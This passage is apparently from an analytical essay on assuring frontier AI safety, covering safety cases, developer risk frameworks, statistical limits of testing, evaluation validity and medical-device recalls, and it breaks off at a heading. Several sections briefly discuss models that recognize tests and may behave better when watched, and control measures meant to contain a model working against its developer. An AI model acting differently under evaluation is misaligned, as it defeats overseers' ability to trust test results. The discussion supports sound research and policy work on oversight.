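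The argument is weakest in the step from the evidence to the claim. Tests showing that a model fails at laboratory tasks can't establish that its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in ten million, so experts would have to estimate that chance by judgement. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

An argument from inability also stops holding as models improve. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since produced a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and a sketch of a safety case based on AI control. A control argument is meant to show that monitoring and restrictions would prevent a catastrophe even if a capable model were working against its developer.

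Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organized in a similar way but concerns real models. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, each of which justifies at most "unlikely" on its own: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour.

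Several weak pieces of evidence can together justify a strong conclusion if they would fail for different reasons, but some of the evidence here could fail for the same reason. If models often recognize tests and behave well during them, assessments of both the earlier and the current models would be too reassuring. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

### Critics of the safety case

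Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the engineering behind it. They compare frontier models with aircraft engines. Engineers test how an engine withstands a bird strike, but their confidence comes mainly from decisions they made throughout its design. AI safety cases rely much more on tests of the finished model. They also object to a template in which test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument for why the results are sufficient.

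The comparison with engines is limited because an aircraft engineer knows roughly how a change to a fan blade will affect the engine, whereas an AI developer often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model. A record of careful decisions is weaker evidence when nobody understands their effects well. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer, and that frontier AI lacks the standards from which other industries derive their requirements. Their advice is easier to apply to choices whose effects are better understood, such as who can use the model or whether it writes out its reasoning in a readable form.

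An older criticism is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011 and urged engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that it had been prepared incompetently and complacently. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and they missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft.

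AI companies have more reason than most to want to conclude that a system is safe enough to release, since a delay can lose them customers and investment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They blame the problem on "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already made.

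One proposed remedy is a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. Some AI researchers want reviewers to read it alongside the safety case, but Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Buhl and colleagues favour independent review. This would address Leveson's worry only if reviewers could see the evidence and would lose nothing by rejecting the case. Buhl and colleagues also report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. The American experience with safety cases for infusion pumps is one of the few possible sources of such evidence.

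### What the companies have promised

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy for assessing and responding to severe risks. Buhl and colleagues distinguish this from a safety case, which concerns a single system. To make a safety case, a developer has to show more than compliance with its own framework. It also has to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

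Anthropic's framework has moved far from fixed rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that the original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. From 2024, Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, partly because its best tests kept changing.

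Anthropic went further in a February 2026 rewrite. It now considers a fixed list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. If a model could help someone with basic technical training build a biological weapon, the developer should make a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

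Anthropic no longer commits to meeting all of these standards on its own. Its reason is that a careful developer that paused alone could leave frontier development to less careful rivals. It would still delay development in some cases, such as if it had a clear lead with a highly capable model and could not yet make the strong argument.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combine thresholds with judgement, as the versions of their frameworks from 2025 show.

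| Framework | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability thresholds; a risk report every three to six months | Whether the safety argument is strong; whether benefits justify the remaining risk | Usually the chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds; safeguards before release at "High", and during development too at "Critical" | Whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
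| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels"; a safety case before external release of a model that reaches one | Whether the safety case shows that risk is acceptably low | Internal governance bodies |

All three specify when stronger safeguards become necessary more precisely than how much risk may remain. None includes a general numerical limit like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, calls for signatories to define criteria for accepting risk.

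Even the thresholds require judgement. Anthropic has one for automated research, which a model crosses if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a measure of effective computing power normally grows ninefold each year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate.

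Applying this threshold requires estimating how fast progress would normally be and what caused any acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition to exclude cases where AI help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In the August report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached this threshold, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company was less confident than before. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

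Outside assessors then agreed with Anthropic about the risk but disagreed about the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, argues from the public evidence that Anthropic has crossed it. She notes that in its stock-market filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A numerical threshold can therefore be harder to agree on than a verbal judgement of risk.

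Verbal judgements can also show that a risk has risen without showing how close it is to being unacceptable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. The company did not plan to release its strongest internal model, but it was not slowing development broadly. Its policy requires it to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but does not specify a rating at which it would have to stop.

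External review has made these judgements easier to challenge. METR (2026) originally concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. When METR reviewed that subject in the August report, its reviewers saw extensive private data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Although METR could publish its main conclusions, outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

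Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

### Can a law make companies manage risk well?

A government could require every developer to follow this cycle. Coglianese and Crum, who favour such management-based rules, argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for prescriptive ones. Developers build models in many ways, and people use them in ways that no regulator has foreseen. A rule that requires one specific safeguard may be useless for some models and obsolete for others within a year, and it may also block valuable uses.

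"Leashes, Not Guardrails" contrasts a guardrail, which is fixed beside a road, with a dog's leash, which allows some freedom but works only if somebody holds the other end. With a leash, the developer would have to study its own system's risks and plan for them, and regulators would have to check that it did so seriously.

The argument against detailed rules is strongest for rules about what a general-purpose model may produce. It is weaker for rules about how a developer secures its model weights or reports incidents, because these practices vary less between models. A company that wants to release its product also has little reason to make the flaws in its plan obvious to regulators.

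The best evidence that management-based rules can work comes from the state pollution laws that Coglianese and Crum mention. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied 14 American states that had adopted such rules to prevent toxic pollution. The rules required factories to review their production processes and plan improvements, but did not specify which changes to make or how far to cut emissions. Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared those subject to the rules with those in other states. The rules were associated with a fall of nearly 30% in reported toxic releases, and plants subject to them were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

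This is a large effect for a requirement that let factories set their own goals. Comparing changes over time helps rule out the possibility that states with planning rules had cleaner factories to begin with. But those states may have differed in other ways that affected pollution, and the plants reported their own emissions. Managers could also save money by wasting fewer chemicals, so planning may have revealed changes they were glad to make. AI safeguards more often cost money or make a product less useful.

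A study like Bennear's would take far too long to detect an effect on rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe happened once a decade without the rules, and the rules cut its frequency by 30%. A researcher would need about 150 catastrophes in the group without the rules to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, which would take roughly 1,500 years. Regulators could instead count more frequent events, such as successful attempts to get around a filter, but they would still need reason to believe that fewer of these events meant fewer catastrophes.

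## What must be measurable for each approach to work?

Catastrophes are too rare to learn from, so assessors have to measure other things and reason from those. A certifier needs a few good measurements of one property, while a risk assessor can work with rougher figures but needs many more of them, including some about the model's users. For the imagined biology model, they would need the following measurements.

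| Approach | What it needs | In the biology example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | A defined quantity | The share of a stated population of prompts that gets a usable harmful answer |
| Compliance | A valid, repeatable test | Reason to think the prompts resemble real misuse and a second laboratory would find the same rate |
| Compliance | A known uncertainty | The margin of error around that rate |
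| Compliance | A decision rule | What the laboratory does if the margin straddles the limit |
| Risk management | A fairly complete list of hazards | Computer break-ins and sabotage as well as pathogens |
| Risk management | Likelihood and severity | How many people try, how many succeed and how many others die |
| Risk management | Evidence about safeguards | The share of determined attempts that the filters stop |
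| Risk management | Feedback from incidents | Reports of misuse, and a count of total use to set them against |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the stages of risk management from planning to mitigation and finds unsolved problems in each. One reason is that most AI risk-management standards were written for systems that do one narrow task. The paper adds that a stage may have few listed problems only because people don't understand it well enough to criticize it.

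### Results close to the limit

Suppose a requirement limits a model's rate of harmful answers to 5%, and a laboratory measures 4%, plus or minus two percentage points. Whether the model passes depends on the decision rule for handling that uncertainty. The standard guidance on such rules is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), known as JCGM 106, from OIML, the international body for legally regulated measurements.

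Under simple acceptance, the model passes because its measured value of 4% is below the 5% limit. Under guarded acceptance, the laboratory first lowers the pass mark by a margin called a guard band, which is commonly as wide as the uncertainty. The pass mark is then 3%, so the same model fails.

An uncertainty of two points conventionally means two standard deviations, so the 5% limit is one standard deviation above the result. If the errors follow a normal curve, there is an 84% chance that the true rate is below the limit. The simple rule passes this model with a 16% chance of being wrong, and that chance would rise to 50% for a result right at the limit. The guarded rule keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model to at most 2.3%, but it also fails some models that meet the requirement.

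A regulator can instead act only on clear evidence of a breach. In an example from OIML, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h. Their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so they issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. Under the same rule, a regulator with a two-point guard band would reject a model only if its measured rate exceeded 7%. The choice of rule determines whether the public or the developer bears the risk of measurement error, and statisticians can't settle who should.

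The uncertainty also has to be small enough for the rule to make sense. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, explains why a simple acceptance criterion cannot by itself define a valid decision rule. When officials use simple acceptance to verify measuring instruments, they may also require the uncertainty to be no more than a third of the permitted error. A similar cap for the 5% limit would be about 1.7 percentage points, so the laboratory would have to reduce its test's uncertainty before it could use the simple rule.

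Using more prompts would reduce the uncertainty. At a measured rate of 4%, about 384 independent prompts give an uncertainty of two percentage points, and about 1,500 reduce it to one. With 1,500 prompts, the guarded pass mark would be 4%, which the model would just meet.

The same reasoning applies to the biology model's certificate. The model complied with six of 10,000 prompts, and the pass mark was ten. If the requirement concerns only those prompts, there is no sampling error. If the prompts stand for a larger population of requests, six failures are compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.12%, which is above the limit of 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit, the laboratory could allow no more than four failures.

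### What a clean result rules out

Many safety tests end with no failures at all. Let p be the probability of failure on each trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, describes companies using the rule, under regulatory requirements, to bound the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials.

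A laboratory needs about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million. Even then, a model that people use a billion times could fail up to a thousand times without contradicting the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the number of queries by the failure probability to project failures in use. The projection depends on what counts as a failure. The paper's narrowest definition covers only harmful answers, while its broadest also covers gibberish and any other answer that isn't a refusal.

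A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when the failures in question are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model's failure rate, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public test set) with no failures shifts the odds about fourteenfold towards the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, so someone who started at 50:50 would still think it 44% likely that the model had the higher rate. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

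Adding more prompts is an inefficient remedy, and Kaur prefers tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If a team of attackers can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure to break a particular model is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. But if the team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety. These percentages are illustrative. A certifier would need to measure them for a real team, which requires some models already known to be safe and others known to be unsafe.

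The rule of three assumes the trials are independent and drawn from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. Test prompts are often less independent than they look. If 300 prompts are rewordings of 30 questions, the laboratory may have learned little more than it would from 30 trials, for which the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

An adaptive attacker violates both parts of this assumption by learning from each refusal and reusing whatever phrasing works. A test in which three million ordinary prompts produced no harmful answers therefore gives no upper bound on how many an attacker can get.

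### What happened with ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers met these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

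Testing takes too long even when engineers fix bugs as they test. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to project how many bugs engineers would have to remove to reach the required reliability. The last of those bugs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for how much confidence a period of failure-free operation justifies. If software has run for a time T without failing, and an observer has no other grounds for confidence, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the software therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, but only a 1 in 11 chance of running for another ten thousand. An observer who wants to be confident for longer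 needs evidence from outside the test.

A developer's good record is one such reason, but a weak one. By a similar calculation, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has a 92% chance of succeeding next time. Even this figure holds only if the new product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. AI developers face the same problem when they cite their experience with earlier models.

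Language models have one advantage in testing because a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once. If each answer takes ten seconds and 10,000 copies run in parallel, three million trials take less than an hour and three billion take about five weeks. By 2011, cheaper computers had already made far longer tests possible for ordinary software. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that doubts about the test itself then become more important, including whether the software that judges the answers is right. For language models, that software is often another language model. Realistic inputs are also scarce. A large developer has billions of real prompts on file, but presumably very few from people trying to build a weapon.

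Nobody could demonstrate that the software met the required failure rate, so aviation regulators instead certified how engineers developed it. Littlewood and Strigini objected that DO-178B, the standard at the time, in effect asked for a very low failure probability but accepted evidence that did not establish it. However, Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178.

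That record took decades to build, and it covers failures to meet requirements. A standard for writing software correctly offers limited protection when the specification itself is dangerous. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, the software that forced the planes' noses down did what its designers had specified.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers can sometimes measure software reliability, and argued that those who only follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini warned against responding to the limits of testing by relying on compliance, because compliance schemes give firms little reason to learn whether their practices work. Their field had recommended good practices for critical software for twenty years but had collected little hard evidence of how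 much those practices helped.

### How good AI evaluations are

AI evaluators have only recently begun to treat their tests as measurements. The tests have been particularly weak on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical methods when comparing models. Without an estimate of uncertainty, a certifier cannot apply a guarded decision rule.

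*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest thing to an agreed standard. It is the first guidance from NAAIMES, a network of public AI institutes from ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. NAAIMES completed it in July 2026 for outside organizations that test models.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, state what the definition leaves out, and justify the tasks they use to measure it. It also warns that automatic scoring leads evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. For the biology model, a multiple-choice virology test is easy to score, but correct answers on it may not help anyone grow a virus.

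Test results are also hard to repeat. Levy and Perl cite shifts of 5–20% after minor rewording, which could be much larger than the two-point uncertainty in the 5% example. Answers also vary when the prompt stays the same, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If a prompt produces a harmful answer one time in 50, a laboratory that sends it once will miss the problem 98% of the time, and one that sends it 50 times will still miss it 36% of the time.

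A test can also fail to draw out a model's full ability. Evaluators try to prevent this through elicitation, adjusting instructions and settings until the model performs as well as the test's purpose demands. They then have to report results on questions they did not use for tuning, or the score will be too high. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test.

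On a benchmark of 500 questions, this leaves 100 to 150. Even if the model failed every one, evaluators using the rule of three could only rule out a success rate above 2–3%. That is weak evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous. This bound also assumes that the evaluators found the best way to prompt the model, and users have far longer to look for a better one.

Running more trials does not help if the model can distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The models in the study are now well over a year old.

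A model may recognize a test without behaving differently because of it, but a laboratory often can't tell whether the model's behaviour has changed. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report whenever a model mentions that it is being tested, and cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Measuring this unspoken recognition is still an open research problem. If the model does behave better when tested, three million clean trials put a very tight bound only on its behaviour in tests.

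Laboratories in older fields check one another by measuring identical samples, but it can be hard for evaluators of a language model to be sure they are testing the same thing. Companies that host the same model may limit it to shorter inputs or store its weights less precisely, and either can change its abilities. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record the host and settings and to investigate large differences from published scores, including the developer's. These steps are a sensible way to find faults, but a laboratory that adjusts its set-up until its score matches the developer's is no longer an independent check on the developer.

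The guidance gives no figure for how closely two competent laboratories should agree, so a certifier cannot use it to estimate how much uncertainty comes from the choice of laboratory. It also covers only automated tests, mainly of capability, and leaves out attacks on safeguards, models acting as agents, models' behavioural tendencies, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. A certificate for the biology model would depend on several of these. The network will give particular attention to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

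### Finding hazards that nobody has listed

A certifier can leave out some hazards and state that it has done so, but a risk assessor needs to identify all of them. No one can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but in some circumstances testers can estimate how much it is missing.

The statistician I. J. Good published the basic idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If many kinds of failure appear only once in testing, more kinds probably remain to be found. For example, if 10,000 random test inputs reveal 12 kinds of failure that each appear only once, the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind is roughly 12 in 10,000.

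*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a rule for when to stop testing. During testing, the tester updates an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a previously unseen failure, and can stop once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The bound has to depend on the test results, because without them the tester cannot rule out a huge number of different failures that are each very rare.

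This is a real improvement on asking experts whether they have thought of everything. In its simplest form, though, it needs independent inputs from one fixed distribution, so attackers are a problem for it, as they are for the rule of three. It also counts only failures that someone or something recognizes when they occur. A harm that builds up over months, or that arises when thousands of copies of a model interact, would not appear in a test of single inputs. The bound also covers how often new failures occur but not their severity, and the failures still missing from the list could be the most severe.

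### Estimating how likely and how bad

Running an experiment is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. About half could use language models, and the others had only the internet. Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%).

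The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. The trial is also evidence about construct validity, here whether written biology tests measure how much a model helps with such tasks, since models of that period scored very well on those tests. A newer model could help much more, and each trial of this kind takes months.

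Experiments cannot show how many people will try to cause harm or how many others will die, so assessors turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Even with that capability, the estimate was 0.4% if governments required checks on orders of synthetic DNA and developers put strong safeguards on their models.

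A risk assessor needs figures like these because they connect a capability to a harm and estimate how much safeguards help. But no one can check a yearly chance of 0.3% against events in any reasonable time. The experts also did badly on the checkable part of the forecast. They typically expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that a model had already done so.

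Medians also don't show how far people disagree. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts alone and then in teams. They had incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

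A risk model combines such judgements. In the earlier example, an assessor multiplied the number of attempts by the share that get past the safeguards and the share of those that succeed. Suppose experts are 90% sure of each of three ranges: 100 to 10,000 attempts a year, 5–20% getting through, and 0.2–20% of those succeeding. The middle estimate is two successes a year. If the three errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a multiplicative scale, the 90% range runs from about 0.07 to 56. If the limit is two a year, this model does almost nothing to settle the decision, but it does show that better information about attackers would narrow the range more than better filters would.

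The combined effect of safeguards is also hard to estimate. Two filters that each stop 95% of attempts would together let through one in 400 if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain why programs that separate teams write for the same task are unlikely to fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one program is more likely to defeat the next. A disguised request that fools one filter may well fool a second, so the two together could protect little better than one.

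Incidents could correct all these estimates if enough people noticed and reported them. Drug regulators have long faced this problem, and their guidance advises against calculating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. AI developers have one advantage, because they can count conversations exactly from their logs, but they usually can't see what a user did afterwards.

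### Where each approach is more exposed

Poor construct validity and models recognizing that they are being tested weaken compliance-based assurance more than risk management, because under compliance the test result determines whether a model passes. A risk assessor who suspects that a model recognized a test can give the result less weight and rely more on other evidence, such as limits on who can use the model, if such evidence exists. A safety case that relies mainly on tests to show that a model can't do harm is about as vulnerable to these problems as a compliance certificate.

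Missed hazards and wide ranges in estimated likelihood and severity are a bigger problem for risk-management-based assurance than for compliance-based assurance. A certifier can avoid estimating likelihood and severity by checking against a requirement that someone else has set, although whoever sets it has to estimate them or guess. Wide ranges also matter because the assessor often works for the developer. When the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.07 to 56 successes a year, an assessor who wants to release the model can find a defensible estimate below the limit. With a public pass mark and a guarded decision rule, the same uncertainty would count against release.

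Adaptive attackers are a problem for both approaches. A certifier can choose a property that attackers do not affect, such as how much computation a developer used in training, but the certification then depends on how that property relates to harm, which nobody has measured well. A risk assessor can hire skilled attackers and estimate how long they take to succeed. Their effort resembles the real threat, but estimating the probability of harm also requires guessing how many real attackers are as skilled and patient.

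## What does medical device regulation show?

Regulators have used both approaches on medical devices for decades, and both have well-documented failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and implantable pacemakers in Class III. Makers can usually sell Class I devices without formal testing. Class II devices typically need 510(k) clearance, and Class III devices need premarket approval.

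To get 510(k) clearance, a maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Bench tests and a written comparison are often enough. To get premarket approval, the maker must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which generally requires a clinical trial.

510(k) clearance is compliance-based assurance, but the device has to match another product, called the predicate, instead of meeting a fixed standard. The reviewer relies on an earlier judgement about the predicate. No such judgement exists for the oldest predicates, which were on sale before a 1976 law introduced device review. Premarket approval is closer to risk management, because reviewers weigh the evidence about one device in its intended use. That evidence can be weak. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues,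 2021) cites a finding that only 27% of the studies behind approved cardiovascular devices were randomized.

### Counting recalls

A recall removes or corrects a product that breaks the law, usually because it is defective or dangerous. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) had premarket approval, and eight were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the system needed reform. An FDA spokeswoman replied that the 80 recalls "should be kept in perspective" (quoted in the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*).

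The 71% is a share of recalls, so it does not measure how likely a 510(k) device is to be recalled. Estimating that also requires knowing how many devices came through each route and how long they were on the market. Dubin and colleagues took every device that entered the market from 2008 to 2017 and followed it until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
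| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a recall of the most serious kind | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Share of all recalled devices | 97% | 3% |

Adjusted for time on the market, the recall rate for devices with premarket approval was 2.7 times that of 510(k) devices, and the rate of the most serious recalls was 7.3 times as high. Premarket approval is used for the most dangerous devices, and their makers more often have to run follow-up studies, which find faults. A pacemaker is more likely than a wheelchair to have a serious recall even if the FDA reviewed both equally well, so the higher rates do not mean that premarket approval is the laxer route.

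A fair comparison would need similar devices that had gone through different routes. A few high-risk devices did take the easier route, 510(k) clearance. The review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* reports that 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices were in Class III, the high-risk class. It adds that even premarket approval might have missed their faults, because its trials are often small.

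More recent evidence supports that doubt. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports on 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. More than a third had a serious recall by July 2025, typically 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main studies had typically followed patients for six to nine months. About 72% of the recalls had causes that predated approval, such as design faults, which reviewers missed despite having clinical data.

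The causes of 510(k) recalls also show a limit of compliance. *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (Maisel, 2011) attributes 28% of these recalls to design, meaning that the devices met their design specifications but did not perform as intended. Checking them more carefully against those specifications would not have prevented the failures.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

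The ASR XL, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, was an artificial hip in which a metal ball turned in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) in July 2008 without a clinical study. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, the high-risk class, but the 1976 law had temporarily let some Class III devices use the easier 510(k) route. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for ending this exception, but the FDA had still not finished in 2012.

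*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates, and their predicates in turn, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain ended with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had long since stopped using all three because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips.

DePuy's own claim of equivalence was also weak. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that DePuy claimed equivalence on three features: the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball. Each resembled a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate". Substantial equivalence also permits small differences at every step, and over dozens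 of steps these can add up to a large one. Comparing each new AI model with the previous one would allow differences to add up in the same way.

Registries that record hip operations found the problem. In September 2008, two months after the American clearance, Australia's registry reported that patients with the implant had a high rate of repeat surgery. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that August.

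According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, implants that failed in patients had worn more than the bench tests submitted for clearance had predicted. Larger balls and loading on the rim of the cup were among the features associated with higher wear. Engineers have since developed harsher tests. The FDA has required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips since 2016 and has approved none.

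A trial could have caught the problem. If the true five-year rates were 13% and 3%, a trial with about 120 patients in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A five-year trial is feasible, although the product may be obsolete by the time it ends. The equivalent calculation for AI catastrophes gave about 1,500 years.

Chains of equivalence remain common. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* examined 51 hip devices that the FDA authorized in the year to May 2020 and linked 32 of them to predicates recalled for design faults. A single hip device can have as many as 242 descendants, so some of these links are very distant, and being linked to a recalled device doesn't make the 32 dangerous. But a reviewer who approves a device because it resembles an older one should check what happened to the older one.

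### The PIP breast implants

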